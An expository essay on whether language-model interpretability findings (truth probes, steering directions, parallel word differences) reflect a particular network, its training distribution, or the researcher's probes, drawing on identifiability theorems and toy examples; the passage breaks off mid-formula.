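# Whether interpretability findings describe a network or its training distribution

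## What a finding inside a language model could be about

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or part of a word), the probability that it comes next. Interpretability research studies the numbers inside these networks. Its findings are usually claims about representation, such as that a model separates true statements from false ones in a particular way, or that a model's refusals depend on a particular quantity. It is less clear what such a claim describes than how to arrive at it. The claim may be true of only one network. It may be true of every network that learns the same text well, in which case it is really about the text. Or it may mostly reflect the example sentences and tools that the researcher chose.

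A finding about the training text should also hold for the next model trained on that text, and someone auditing models for dishonesty could reuse it. If the finding is about only one network, researchers have to start again with each new one.

### A probe for truth

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The network has 32 layers, and after each layer it represents every token with 4,096 numbers, called activations. They took the activations at the final full stop, where information from the whole sentence can have collected, and used them to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations. Their linear probe subtracts the average activation, takes the dot product with a learned vector w, and converts the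 result into a probability that the statement is true.

The vector w is their truth direction. More generally, a direction is a vector in activation space along which researchers read or change a concept. From layer 4 onwards, the probe separates true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same simple kind.

This result could be about at least four things. The first is the training distribution, meaning the probabilities of texts in the process that produced the training data. People write differently around true and false claims, and a good predictor of their writing might have to track the difference. The second is the model's predictive distribution, meaning the next-token probabilities it assigns after every possible context, including contexts that never occur in training. The third is the weights of this particular network, since another network might compute the same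 predictions differently. The fourth is the set of sentences about cities that the probe learned from.

That last possibility is plausible. When Poulis and colleagues applied the probe to negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the versions from layers 4 to 10 labeled nearly all of them incorrectly. An earlier paper, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), points out that a feature such as "close association" correlates with truth in plain statements, because Paris and France are closely associated, but with falsehood in negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements cannot distinguish this feature from truth, which may explain the reversed labels. By the middle layers the reversal disappears, so the probe does seem to detect something closer to truth there. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed"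 with their own statements, which are all simple and uncontroversial.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, explains that a probe's score depends on the probe, the dataset used for probing, the model, and the dataset on which the model was trained. As a partial remedy for this mix of influences, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each score with a floor (how well some simple input already predicts the label) and a ceiling (how well the full input could predict it). Garg applied a floor computed from the text alone to four influential probing studies of language models, one of them on truth. Some of the studies' claims held up, while the text itself largely explained others.

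### How a next-token predictor works

Telling the predictive distribution apart from the weights requires a look at the last step of the computation. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, describe a next-token predictor as a pair of functions. The function f maps a context x to a vector f(x), the embedding. The function g maps each token y in the vocabulary to a vector g(y), the unembedding. The probability that y comes next is

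p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′ and makes the probabilities add up to one. A token whose vector lines up with the embedding gets a high probability. For any two tokens a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)), so the predictions depend on the vectors only through dot products of this sort.

For example, suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with f(x) = (2, 1) and g("yes") − g("no") = (1, −1). The dot product is 1, which makes "yes" about 2.7 times as likely as "no". We can build a second network by doubling the first coordinate of every embedding and halving the first coordinate of every unembedding. The same context then gives (4, 1)·(0.5, −1), which is also 1. The two networks make the same predictions for every context, so they are distribution-equivalent, but their vectors differ, as do the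 lengths of those vectors and the angles between them. However, if a straight line separates the embeddings of two groups of contexts in the first network, a straight line also separates them in the second.

A feature of a network is identifiable if the predictive distribution fixes it, up to a stated class of transformations. Formally, a model with parameters θ is identifiable up to an equivalence relation ~ if p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′. A looser relation permits more differences between networks with equal predictions. Such networks can differ in ways other than stretching, and it takes a theorem to show that those differences are as harmless. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all distribution-equivalent models or in none.

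The formula contains the last layer's output, f(x), but nothing computed earlier in the network. The earlier vectors, called hidden activations, affect the predictions only through f(x). Two networks could have exactly the same f and g and still compute f(x) through different intermediate steps.

Most probes work on those intermediate steps. The early truth probe reads layer 4 of 32, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four types of truth probe and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset. Hidden activations also contain information that the predictions don't reveal. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probing work has recovered sentence structure from them, and even the correct answer in cases where the model's output was wrong. An argument from equal predictions to equal representations therefore needs a further step to extend it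 from the final embedding to the earlier layers that researchers usually study.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Training a classifier is one way to obtain a direction. Marks and Tegmark preferred a simpler method, the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones. The two methods can give different vectors from the same sentences. Suppose the model represents truth along one vector and an irrelevant feature along another that is not quite perpendicular to it. A trained classifier reduces its errors by tilting away from the irrelevant feature, so it separates true statements from false ones well but points somewhat away from the truth vector. The difference of means does not make this adjustment.

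Marks and Tegmark used steering to test which vector the network responds to. Steering means changing a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or removing one from them. Their prompts listed claims about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and ended with an unlabelled claim. They added a truth direction to the activations of a false claim and measured how far the output moved towards TRUE. A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant that the model labelled false claims TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. Both the trained classifier and the difference of means took their directions from the same statements about cities. In LLaMA-2-13B, the classifier's direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two probes classified the Spanish claims about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55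 and 0.58.

In the same experiment, a difference of means taken from text unrelated to facts, which ended in either likely or unlikely words, scored 0.70 in the smaller model. Yet as a truth classifier, that probe did worse than chance on some datasets. The high correlation between truth and probability among the Spanish claims may partly explain the score, but Marks and Tegmark list it as unexplained.

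A concept is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, and the network uses the concept if its outputs depend on what the probe reads. One reason a concept can be decodable but unused, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that activations may carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a language model's representations by projecting out one linear probe after another. Removing a property that probes could read very accurately did not necessarily hurt the model's predictions much.

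*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) draws a finer distinction using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Removing features that both the model and a probe used flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

Decodability alone is also fairly easy to achieve. Anyone with an atlas can tell whether the sentence "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and no activation can contain more information about the answer than the sentence did. A successful linear probe does show that the information is in an accessible form. But truth could be linearly decodable in every network trained on a given body of text even if the networks differ in whether, and where, their later layers use it.

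### Three views and two comparisons

On the distribution view, a finding describes regularities in the training text that any network must reflect to predict the text well. On the network view, it describes the internals that one training run happened to produce. On the analyst view, it describes the examples, labels and tools that the analyst used. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list a very similar question among the open problems of interpretability. They ask whether structure in hidden representations comes from surface patterns in the input data, the model's processing, or the minds of the researchers.

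The distribution view merges two of the candidate subjects by treating a good network's predictive distribution as a stand-in for the training distribution. The two never match perfectly, because the exponential in the formula gives every possible string a probability above zero, as Marconato and colleagues note, while many strings have no chance of appearing in real text.

Two experiments can help determine whether a finding describes the network or its training distribution. One retrains the same architecture on the same text, starting from different random weights. The other trains the same architecture on different text.

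| | Same data, new random start | Same architecture, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution view | The finding recurs | The finding changes where the new text treats the concept differently |
| Network view | The finding may fail to recur, even if the predictions barely move | The finding may change, though a shared random start could preserve some of it |
| Analyst view | The finding recurs as long as the sentences and the probe stay the same | The finding recurs, for the same reason |

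Retraining on the same data cannot separate the distribution view from the analyst view, because both imply that the finding will recur. Changing the data can separate them, but only if the change affects the concept in question. Two large crawls of the English-language web presumably contain much the same information about Paris, so a truth direction that survives a switch between them counts against neither view. The analyst view can also be tested with less work by keeping the network fixed and changing the sentences, as Poulis and colleagues did with negation.

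Another difficulty with retraining is that it also changes the model's predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far the next-token probabilities of retrained models diverge. During training, the models' predictions first became more similar, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in smaller ones. Predictions agreed more for frequent tokens and function words than for rare tokens and content words, which include the place names that many truth probes depend on. If a finding differs between two small retrained models, a defender of the distribution view can therefore fairly reply that their predictive distributions differed too.

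Much still seems to stay the same when a model is retrained. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs of the open Pythia models, reports that token representations remain similar across random seeds. However, representations that are similar on average may still differ in the property a particular probe measures. Biderman and colleagues warn that studying a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats the details of each seed as noise. Those details may be the finding if interpretability describes the individual network.

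Researchers sometimes run both comparisons together. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which studies speech models that switch from one language to another during training, uses the similarity between models trained on the same language from different random starts as its upper reference point. Its lower reference point is the similarity between models with no training data in common. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varies both factors to study how a preference, such as a liking for elephants, passes between models. In the Pythia family, transfer was stronger between models with the same random start but different data orders than between models with the same data order but different random starts. Among OLMo-1B models trained on three different corpora, sharing a random start made no detectable difference. The importance of the random start seems to vary between model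 families, which is a reason not to draw a general conclusion from one family.

### Why a fine-tuned descendant is weak evidence

Retraining a large model is expensive, but comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version is a poor substitute. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, was fine-tuned from the finished weights of Llama-3.1-8B, so it inherits the effects of both the original training text and the particular network. If a truth direction from one model works in the other, that agreement is therefore expected on both the distribution view and the network view.

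Research on model lineage, which tries to establish whether one model descends from another, gives some idea of how much of a model carries over through further training. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that several measures of weight similarity score close to 1 for models post-trained from the same base, too close to tell the variants apart, although a measure based on the orientation of the weights could distinguish them. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports that large models usually keep most of their original representations through fine-tuning. Similarity to the original model fell with each further round of fine-tuning, but some remained after several rounds.

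The trace of a model's random start can survive even a drastic change of training text. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) took a small base model and trained one copy further on children's stories and another on computer code. It then compared each descendant with a model that had a different random start but the same later training. Its method identified the true descendant both times.

Agreement between related models, such as two chat models fine-tuned from the same base, is therefore not independent replication and adds little evidence. Disagreement can be more informative. If a direction stops working after fine-tuning even though most of the weights have barely moved, the finding depended on something that fine-tuning changed, and a researcher can look for it.

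## The case for the distribution: what equal predictions force networks to share

Agreement between two networks with no common ancestor would be better evidence for the distribution view than agreement between related networks. There is a mathematical reason to expect such agreement in the last step of the computation. If two next-token predictors assign the same probabilities after every context, then under a fairly mild condition their embeddings can differ only by a linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3.

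### From equal predictions to a linear map

Take two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), whose vectors have the same number of coordinates, d, and whose predictions agree for every context and token. Pick any token y₀ as a reference, and write g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀) for the unembedding of y measured from it. As before, f(x)·g₀(y) is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀. Since the predictions agree,

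f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y) for every context x and every token y.

Working with ratios removes the sum in the denominator of the probability formula, which could otherwise differ between the two models.

Now choose d tokens whose vectors g₀(y) are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Make these vectors the columns of a matrix G, and make the second model's vectors for the same tokens the columns of G′. The d equations for these tokens then become a single one, Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x), where ᵀ marks the transpose. G has an inverse because its columns are independent, so

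f(x) = M f′(x), with M = (Gᵀ)⁻¹G′ᵀ.

M contains only unembeddings, so it is the same for every context. It linearly maps the second model's embedding of any text to the first model's, even if the two networks computed their embeddings in quite different ways.

M also has an inverse. To see this, choose d contexts whose embeddings in the first model are independent. M produces these d independent vectors from the second model's embeddings of the same contexts, and only an invertible matrix can do that. Substituting f′(x) = M⁻¹f(x) into the equation of dot products then gives

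g₀(y) = M⁻ᵀ g₀′(y),

where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose. The unembeddings change in whatever way compensates for the change in the embeddings. The earlier example, with its doubled and halved coordinates, is a simple case.

The proof twice assumed that enough independent vectors exist. This assumption, called the diversity condition, requires the embeddings f(x) to span the whole d-dimensional space, and the vectors g₀(y) to do the same. Roeder and colleagues required both models to satisfy it, but Marconato and colleagues show that only one needs to.

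For the unembeddings, the condition requires at least d + 1 tokens. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) conclude that GPT-2 easily satisfies the condition because it has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of coordinates in its vectors. But the count shows only that the condition can hold. Roeder and colleagues add that networks start from random weights, and random vectors are almost never exactly dependent. That seems right, but training could still push the unembeddings close to a smaller subspace, and then a tiny difference in predictions could go with a large difference in embeddings.

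Real networks never make exactly equal predictions, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how close trained networks come to the theoretical result. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate as strongly as possible. The average correlation is 1 if one set is an invertible linear image of the other, and 0 if the sets are uncorrelated.

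Their first test was a simulation that met all the theorem's conditions by design. They fitted a network to points in a plane sorted into 18 classes, then used its outputs as labels to train two new networks of the same architecture from different random starts. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map aligned the two sets of embeddings almost perfectly. In a second test, pairs of networks learned to match the top and bottom halves of small photographs. The linear similarity between the networks rose with the amount of training data and with network width, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden units.

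For language models, they ran about 2,000 sentences through the four released sizes of GPT-2 and compared every pair of models at four depths. The last layers were much more similar than the earlier ones. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, but doesn't quite test it, because the four models have vectors of different lengths and make different predictions, so neither premise holds.

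### When part of the space does no work

Marconato and colleagues drop both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimension. One of their examples shows what can go wrong without diversity. The model has two coordinates and three tokens, with unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Because all three unembeddings have the same first coordinate, the first coordinate of an embedding adds the same amount to every token's score and cancels out of the probabilities. Adding a wavy function of the context to that coordinate would not change any prediction, and no linear map would undo the change.

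Such a coordinate can also make a linear probe fail. Suppose three contexts have first coordinates 1, 2 and 3 and the same second coordinate. A linear probe can separate the first context from the other two with a threshold at 1.5. An equivalent model can give the same contexts first coordinates of 2, 1 and 3. The first context then lies between the other two, so no linear probe can separate it from them. Without diversity, then, a probe can succeed in one model and fail in another that makes identical predictions.

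The general theorem deals with this by discarding the parts of the space that don't affect the dot product of f(x) and g₀(y). Projecting the span of the unembedding differences g₀(y) onto the span of the embeddings gives a subspace E, and projecting the span of the embeddings onto the span of the unembedding differences gives a subspace U. Only the component of f(x) in E and the component of g₀(y) in U contribute to the dot product. E and U have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. For instance, if the embeddings in a three-dimensional model use only coordinates 1 and 2, while the unembedding differences use only coordinates 1 and 3, then only coordinate 1 contributes to the dot product and the effective complexity is 1.

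Their Theorem 5 shows that two models make the same predictions if and only if they have the same effective complexity and a matched pair of invertible linear maps relates them. One map takes the E component of the first model's embeddings to the E component of the second's. The other map does the same for the U components of the unembeddings, and together the maps preserve all the dot products. The models can differ in any way outside E and U.

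This version allows models of different sizes. If a model with 4,096 coordinates and one with 2,048 made identical predictions, their effective complexity could be at most 2,048, so at least half the dimensions of the larger model's space would contribute nothing to its predictions. Effective complexity is a property of the predictive distribution, since every network with that distribution has the same value.

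The theorem requires the two models to share a vocabulary, so it does not cover comparisons between model families that split text into tokens differently. Marconato and colleagues suspect that a similar result holds for the tokens that two different vocabularies have in common, but they have not proved it.

### Turning a probe into a question

The definition of a next-token predictor does not include the labels that researchers give to probes, such as "English" or "true". Marconato and colleagues introduce these labels by treating a concept as a question that someone could append to the text.

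Let s be a context such as "All roads lead to Rome", and let q be the query "Is the text written in English?" Joining them gives a longer context, sq, after which the model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". The probability formula does not connect the embedding of the longer context, f(sq), to the embedding of the original one, f(s), so the relation between them could in principle be arbitrarily complicated.

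It is simple if there are a single matrix A and a single vector a such that, for every context s,

f(sq) = A f(s) + a.

Marconato and colleagues call this relational linearity. They require the two sides to agree only within a chosen subspace Γ of unembedding differences, which represents the answers of interest. For a yes-or-no question, Γ can be the line through r = g("yes") − g("no").

A linear probe follows almost immediately. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after sq is

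r·f(sq) = r·(A f(s) + a) = (Aᵀr)·f(s) + r·a.

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the embedding of s alone, with the vector w = Aᵀr and the constant b = r·a. Its score is the natural log of how many times as likely the model would make "yes" as "no" if someone appended the question to s. A score of 2, for example, means that "yes" would be about 7.4 times as likely as "no" and would have 88% of their combined probability.

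This step turns a finding about vectors into one about predictions, but it also narrows what the finding means. An ordinary probe learns from a researcher's labels, whereas the probe defined here reproduces the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. Suppose the query were "Is this statement true?" If the model's activations contained the right answer but its output was wrong, the probe would give the wrong answer too.

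The wording of the query matters too. A model may respond differently to "Is the text written in English?" than to a version that asks the model to choose option A or B. Marconato and colleagues count two queries as paraphrases for a given model only if the log-ratios of their corresponding answers stay proportional in every context. Relational linearity is interesting only when the answer depends on the context. If a query tells the model to reply with 42 whatever came before, and the model does so, the equation holds trivially with A set to zero.

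### All equivalent models or none

Suppose that one of two equivalent models satisfies relational linearity. If the diversity condition holds and the dimensions are equal, we can replace f with M f′ in the equation above and multiply both sides by M⁻¹:

f′(sq) = (M⁻¹AM) f′(s) + M⁻¹a.

The second model also satisfies relational linearity, with a different matrix and constant vector. This is the case where Γ is the whole space. For a smaller Γ, the same steps work, and the line through r becomes the line through Mᵀr. The argument also works in reverse, so either both models have the property or neither does.

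Theorem 14 of Marconato and colleagues extends this result to models that fail the diversity condition, with two restrictions. For the English query, these amount to r lying in U and the probe vector w lying in E. If r were perpendicular to U, "yes" and "no" would be equally likely after every context, and the property would hold trivially. The restriction on w matters more in practice because it excludes probes that read a coordinate with no influence on the predictions, like the one an equivalent model could reorder. When the diversity condition holds, E and U are the whole space, so both restrictions are always met.

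Under the diversity condition, any probe score w·f(x) + b on one model's final embedding equals (Mᵀw)·f′(x) + b on the other's. So a probe for any concept in one model, however the labels were chosen, has a counterpart in the other that gives the same score to every text.

Steering vectors also have counterparts in the equivalent model. Adding a vector v to f(s) changes the score of a probe w by w·v. To change the score for "Is the text written in English?" without changing the scores for "Is it in Italian?" and "Does it contain a plus sign?", v must be perpendicular to the Italian and plus-sign probe vectors but not to the English one. Such a v exists unless the English probe vector is a linear combination of the other two. In the equivalent model, the probe vectors become Mᵀw and the steering vector becomes M⁻¹v. The dot products are unchanged, so the steering vector works in both models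 or in neither.

This is steering in a limited sense, though. In a transformer, changing f(s) affects the prediction of the token right after s, but the network computes f(sq) from the hidden activations for s, not from f(s). Adding v would therefore change the probe's output without changing how the network answers the question.

### Parallel differences between words

A different kind of linear property concerns pairs of words. Researchers have often found that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Lemma 8 of Marconato and colleagues restates this as a fact about probabilities. The two unembedding differences are parallel, at least within U, if and only if there is a non-zero number β such that, for every context s,

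log [p("easy" | s) / p("easiest" | s)] = β · log [p("lucky" | s) / p("luckiest" | s)].

One direction of the proof is easy. If the first difference vector is β times the second, its dot product with any embedding is also β times as large, and these dot products are the log-ratios.

When β is 1, any context that makes "easy" 20 times as likely as "easiest" also makes "lucky" 20 times as likely as "luckiest". Grammar gives some reason to expect this, because a phrase like "It was very" favours the plain form of both adjectives. But the condition must hold in every context, including idioms. "Take it" strongly favours "easy" over "easiest" and presumably does much less for "lucky" over "luckiest". Exact parallelism is therefore probably an idealisation of real models.

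Theorem 15 implies that if two differences are parallel within U in one model, the corresponding differences are parallel within the corresponding subspace of every equivalent model. Under the diversity condition, they are parallel without the restriction to a subspace, with the same β. The theorem doesn't depend on the words having any meaning. Marconato and colleagues note that the differences between random strings such as "1fv0sywi" could also be parallel if the probabilities had the right symmetry. They think the symmetries people observe probably come from regularities in human writing. They are surprised that plots of real models seem to show more parallelism than their theorem guarantees.

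Word differences can also serve as probes. For example, the vector g("Rome") − g("Roma") might read out whether a text is in English or Italian. In an equivalent model, the same matrix, Mᵀ, transforms both the word difference and the probe vector, so if they match in one model, they also match in the other.

### Two models with the same predictions

A small example shows which facts about the vectors can differ between models that make equal predictions. Models A and B each have two coordinates, two contexts and three tokens: a, b and a reference token at zero.

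| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| f(s₁) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| f(s₂) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| g(a) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| g(b) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| g(reference) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In both models, f(s₁) has a dot product of 1 with g(a) and 0 with g(b), while f(s₂) has 0 with g(a) and 1 with g(b). The models therefore make the same predictions. After s₁, for example, each gives about 58% probability to token a and splits the rest equally between the other two tokens. Both models also satisfy the diversity condition.

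The two models have quite different geometry. The angle between g(a) and g(b) is 90 degrees in model A and about 117 degrees in model B. The angle between the two context embeddings is 90 degrees in A and about 63 degrees in B. A researcher who used angles to judge whether two concepts are independent, or whether two texts are similar, would reach different conclusions about the two models even though their predictions are identical.

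The relation between embeddings and unembeddings also changes. The vector g(a) − g(b), which reads out whether token a or token b is more likely, is (1, −1) in both models. In A, the difference between the context embeddings, f(s₁) − f(s₂), is also (1, −1), so it is parallel to the readout. In B it is (2, 0), which is 45 degrees from the readout.

This affects the difference-of-means method. With one context in each group, its direction is f(s₁) − f(s₂). Suppose we add a third context whose embedding is (1, 2) in A and (2, 3) in B. Both models again make the same predictions for it, and both favour token b, as they do after s₂. If the probe's threshold lies halfway between s₁ and s₂, model A's probe groups the new context with s₂, while model B's groups it with s₁. The same method therefore classifies the new context differently in two models with identical predictions.

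The difference of means, however, is reliable as a steering vector. Adding f(s₁) − f(s₂) to an embedding has the same effect on the predictions in both models, because its dot products with the unembeddings are the same in both. Steering with the readout vector, g(a) − g(b), has different effects in the two models. Adding it to f(s₂) in model A reproduces the predictions for s₁, with 58% for token a. In model B, adding it gives token a about 51% and raises the reference token from 21% to 31%.

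This is because embedding differences and steering vectors are multiplied by M⁻¹ between equivalent models, while probe vectors and unembedding differences are multiplied by Mᵀ. A vector of one kind can therefore stand in for one of the other kind only because of the particular coordinates a network uses. This may be relevant to Marks and Tegmark's finding that the difference of means steered LLaMA-2-13B much better than a trained classifier's vector did, but they worked with hidden activations, to which the theorem doesn't apply directly.

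For the final embeddings and unembeddings, and assuming diversity and equal dimension, the facts sort as follows.

| Fact about the vectors | Same in all equivalent models? |
|---|---|
| Some linear probe separates two groups of texts | Yes |
| The components of the probe vector | No |
| Two unembedding differences are parallel, with a given ratio of lengths | Yes |
| The dot product of an embedding with an unembedding difference | Yes |
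| The length of a vector | No |
| The angle between two embeddings, or between two unembeddings | No |
| An embedding difference is parallel to an unembedding difference | No |
| Which texts have the most similar embeddings, by distance or angle | No |

So the predictive distribution determines whether a linear property exists, but not which vector expresses it, or that vector's length and its angles to other vectors. "The English direction" in a single network is one coordinate description of something that all equivalent networks share. A fair measure for comparing networks should therefore ignore differences that don't affect their predictions. Cosine similarity can change under an invertible linear map, but Nielsen and colleagues note that several popular measures based on canonical correlation analysis stay the same.

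### The strongest version of the view, and what the theorems support

The strongest form of the distribution view combines these theorems with the assumption that a body of text determines the predictions of any network that learns it well enough. The text would then also determine which linear properties the final embeddings have, and the architecture, random initialization and data order could affect only the coordinates. If a researcher found a linear probe for English in one such network, every other such network would have one too, including those nobody has trained yet. Repeating the experiment on ten more would only find the same property in different coordinates.

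According to Marconato and colleagues, two models must make the same predictions, and the theorem applies, if each fits the text as well as its dimension allows and has enough capacity to represent the true distribution exactly. But they doubt that real models have this capacity. A model's dimension limits which distributions it can express, and perhaps no finite dimension is large enough for human text. For simplicity, they also ignore the possibility that training stops at a suboptimal solution.

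The theorems also require exact agreement on every possible string, including strings unlike anything in the training data. Close agreement is not enough, because Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can make almost the same predictions, by a standard measure, while their embeddings are far from linearly related.

Even where all the conditions hold, Marconato and colleagues claim less than the strong view does. They try to explain why linear properties are so widespread, but leave open why they arise. Their "all or none" result would also hold if no equivalent model had a given linear property. For some predictive distributions, the answer to "Is the text written in English?" would depend on f(s) non-linearly, and every equivalent model would then lack the linear probe. The theorem gives no reason to think that the distributions of real language models are different. Marconato and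 colleagues mention work by Yibo Jiang and others that does address why linear properties arise, using assumptions about hidden variables behind natural text.

Where a linear property comes from matters for the distribution view, because the text is not the only possible source. The output formula already forces the log-ratios between token probabilities to be linear functions of a vector with a limited number of coordinates, and the training method may favour some predictors over others that fit the data equally well. A linear property from either source would still be a fact about the predictive distribution, and all equivalent networks would still share it, but the network would not have learned it from the text.

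## The case for the network: the same behaviour from different internals

The network view is compatible with all the equivalence theorems, because the theorems cover only the last layer. Two networks with identical predictions may still compute their final embeddings differently, so a finding about layer 12 may be true of only one of them.

### Below the final embedding

Nielsen and colleagues write that extending their analysis to earlier layers would first require identifiability results for intermediate representations, which they call an open problem.

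If two networks make the same predictions, we can infer little about whether their internals match, as a toy example shows. A lamp is off at first. Three people in turn either flip its switch (1) or leave it alone (0), and we call their choices a, b and c. The lamp ends up on if an odd number of people flipped the switch.

Network P first computes u, which is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they agree. Its hidden layer holds u and c, and it outputs 1 ("on") if those two differ. Network Q first computes v, which is 1 if b and c differ and 0 if they agree. Its hidden layer holds a and v, and it outputs 1 if those two differ.

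| Choices (a, b, c) | Lamp after two people | P's hidden layer (u, c) | Q's hidden layer (a, v) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | off | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | on | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | off | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | on | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Both networks give the correct output for all eight combinations of choices. If they embed the output in the same way and have the same unembeddings, they are distribution-equivalent, and their last layers are identical.

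Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the hidden layer to read whether the lamp was on after the first two people. In P the probe works perfectly, because u records exactly that. In Q the probe can do no better than guessing, because Q stores the same pair of numbers whether the lamp was on or off at that point. Steering P by switching u from 0 to 1 reverses its final answer, but Q has no such quantity to switch. "The network keeps track of the lamp" would therefore be a correct and causally tested finding about P but false of Q.

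Real transformers usually discard less than this, since each layer adds its results to the activations it receives. Q might keep a, b and c alongside v, and the lamp's intermediate state could then be computed from them. A linear probe would still fail, because its score would have to rise with a when b is 0 and fall with a when b is 1, but the weight it gives to a is the same in both cases.

A language model also has to predict the next token at every point in a text, including just after the second person's turn. That creates some pressure to work out the intermediate state there, because the text might continue with "The lamp is now". But a network could compute that state only once those words appear. Predicting at every point probably narrows the range of possible mechanisms, but not to one.

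The example can't show how often training produces each kind of network, which is an empirical question. Training might nearly always produce P, and trained networks are more orderly than the theorems require.

### More parallel lines than the theorem guarantees

One sign of this order is the evidence of relational linearity that Hernandez and others found in hidden layers, as Marconato and colleagues mention. Relational linearity means that a linear map can replace appending a question. No theorem requires hidden layers to have this property.

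Another sign is the extra parallelism that surprised Marconato and colleagues. Their theorem guarantees that word differences parallel in one model are also parallel in another with the same predictions, but only within the part of the space that affects predictions. Suppose every embedding in a model has 0 as its second coordinate. The second coordinate of the unembeddings then has no effect on predictions. The differences "easy" minus "easiest" and "lucky" minus "luckiest" could both be (1, 0) in one model, but (1, 50) and (1, −30) in another model with the same predictions.

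Researchers often look for such patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), which plots vectors along the directions in which they vary most. In the second model, PCA would mostly show the useless coordinate, and the two differences would point in nearly opposite directions. But plots of real models consistently seem to show parallel lines, so Marconato and colleagues infer that the useless components must be small in those models. They offer two possible reasons why, since the predictions alone do not explain it.

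The diversity condition may hold in the models that people have plotted. A developer who fixes the dimension in advance may happen to choose one that the embeddings and the unembedding differences both fill. That leaves no unused dimensions for distortions, so parallel differences stay parallel in every equivalent model of that dimension. The plots would then be evidence about the predictive distribution and would not support the network view.

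Alternatively, the training algorithm or the architecture may favour tidy solutions among the many that make the same predictions. The network view would then be right that the predictive distribution doesn't determine the parallelism. But if the same bias acts on every network trained in the usual way, the parallelism will keep recurring. The finding would then describe a way of training networks rather than any one network, and it might disappear under a different optimiser or architecture.

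Researchers could partly settle the matter in open models by measuring how many dimensions the unembedding differences span. But diversity can't explain some of the plots. One example that Marconato and colleagues cite comes from Marks and Tegmark, who worked with hidden activations, and the diversity condition concerns only the last layer. The order in those plots must have another source, which could be a bias in training or the text itself, acting in a way that no theorem yet describes.

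### Two ways to add

Training can produce different mechanisms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, which means finding the remainder when the sum is divided by 59. Many of the networks learned to place the 59 numbers around a circle, but they used the circle in at least two ways.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, just as an hour hand that starts at 10 and moves forward 3 hours ends at 1. The Pizza algorithm takes the point midway between the two numbers and finds which slice of the disc it falls in. Clock requires the network to multiply its inputs. Attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, can do this. Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers can compute easily.

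A standard one-layer transformer learned Clock, and a version with its attention held constant learned Pizza. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention. All those in the main comparison reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, but as attention increased, the algorithm they learned changed from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more attention to learn Clock. Other solutions were also common. Only about 34% of the perfectly accurate one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left most of the non-circular solutions for later study.

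So the same training set and the same accuracy are compatible with quite different algorithms. This counts against the idea that data alone fixes the mechanism. It does not show that two networks with the same predictive distribution can differ in this way, because Clock and Pizza networks agree only on the top answer. For a circle with frequency k, Pizza multiplies Clock's score for each answer by

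|cos(πk(a − b)/59)|.

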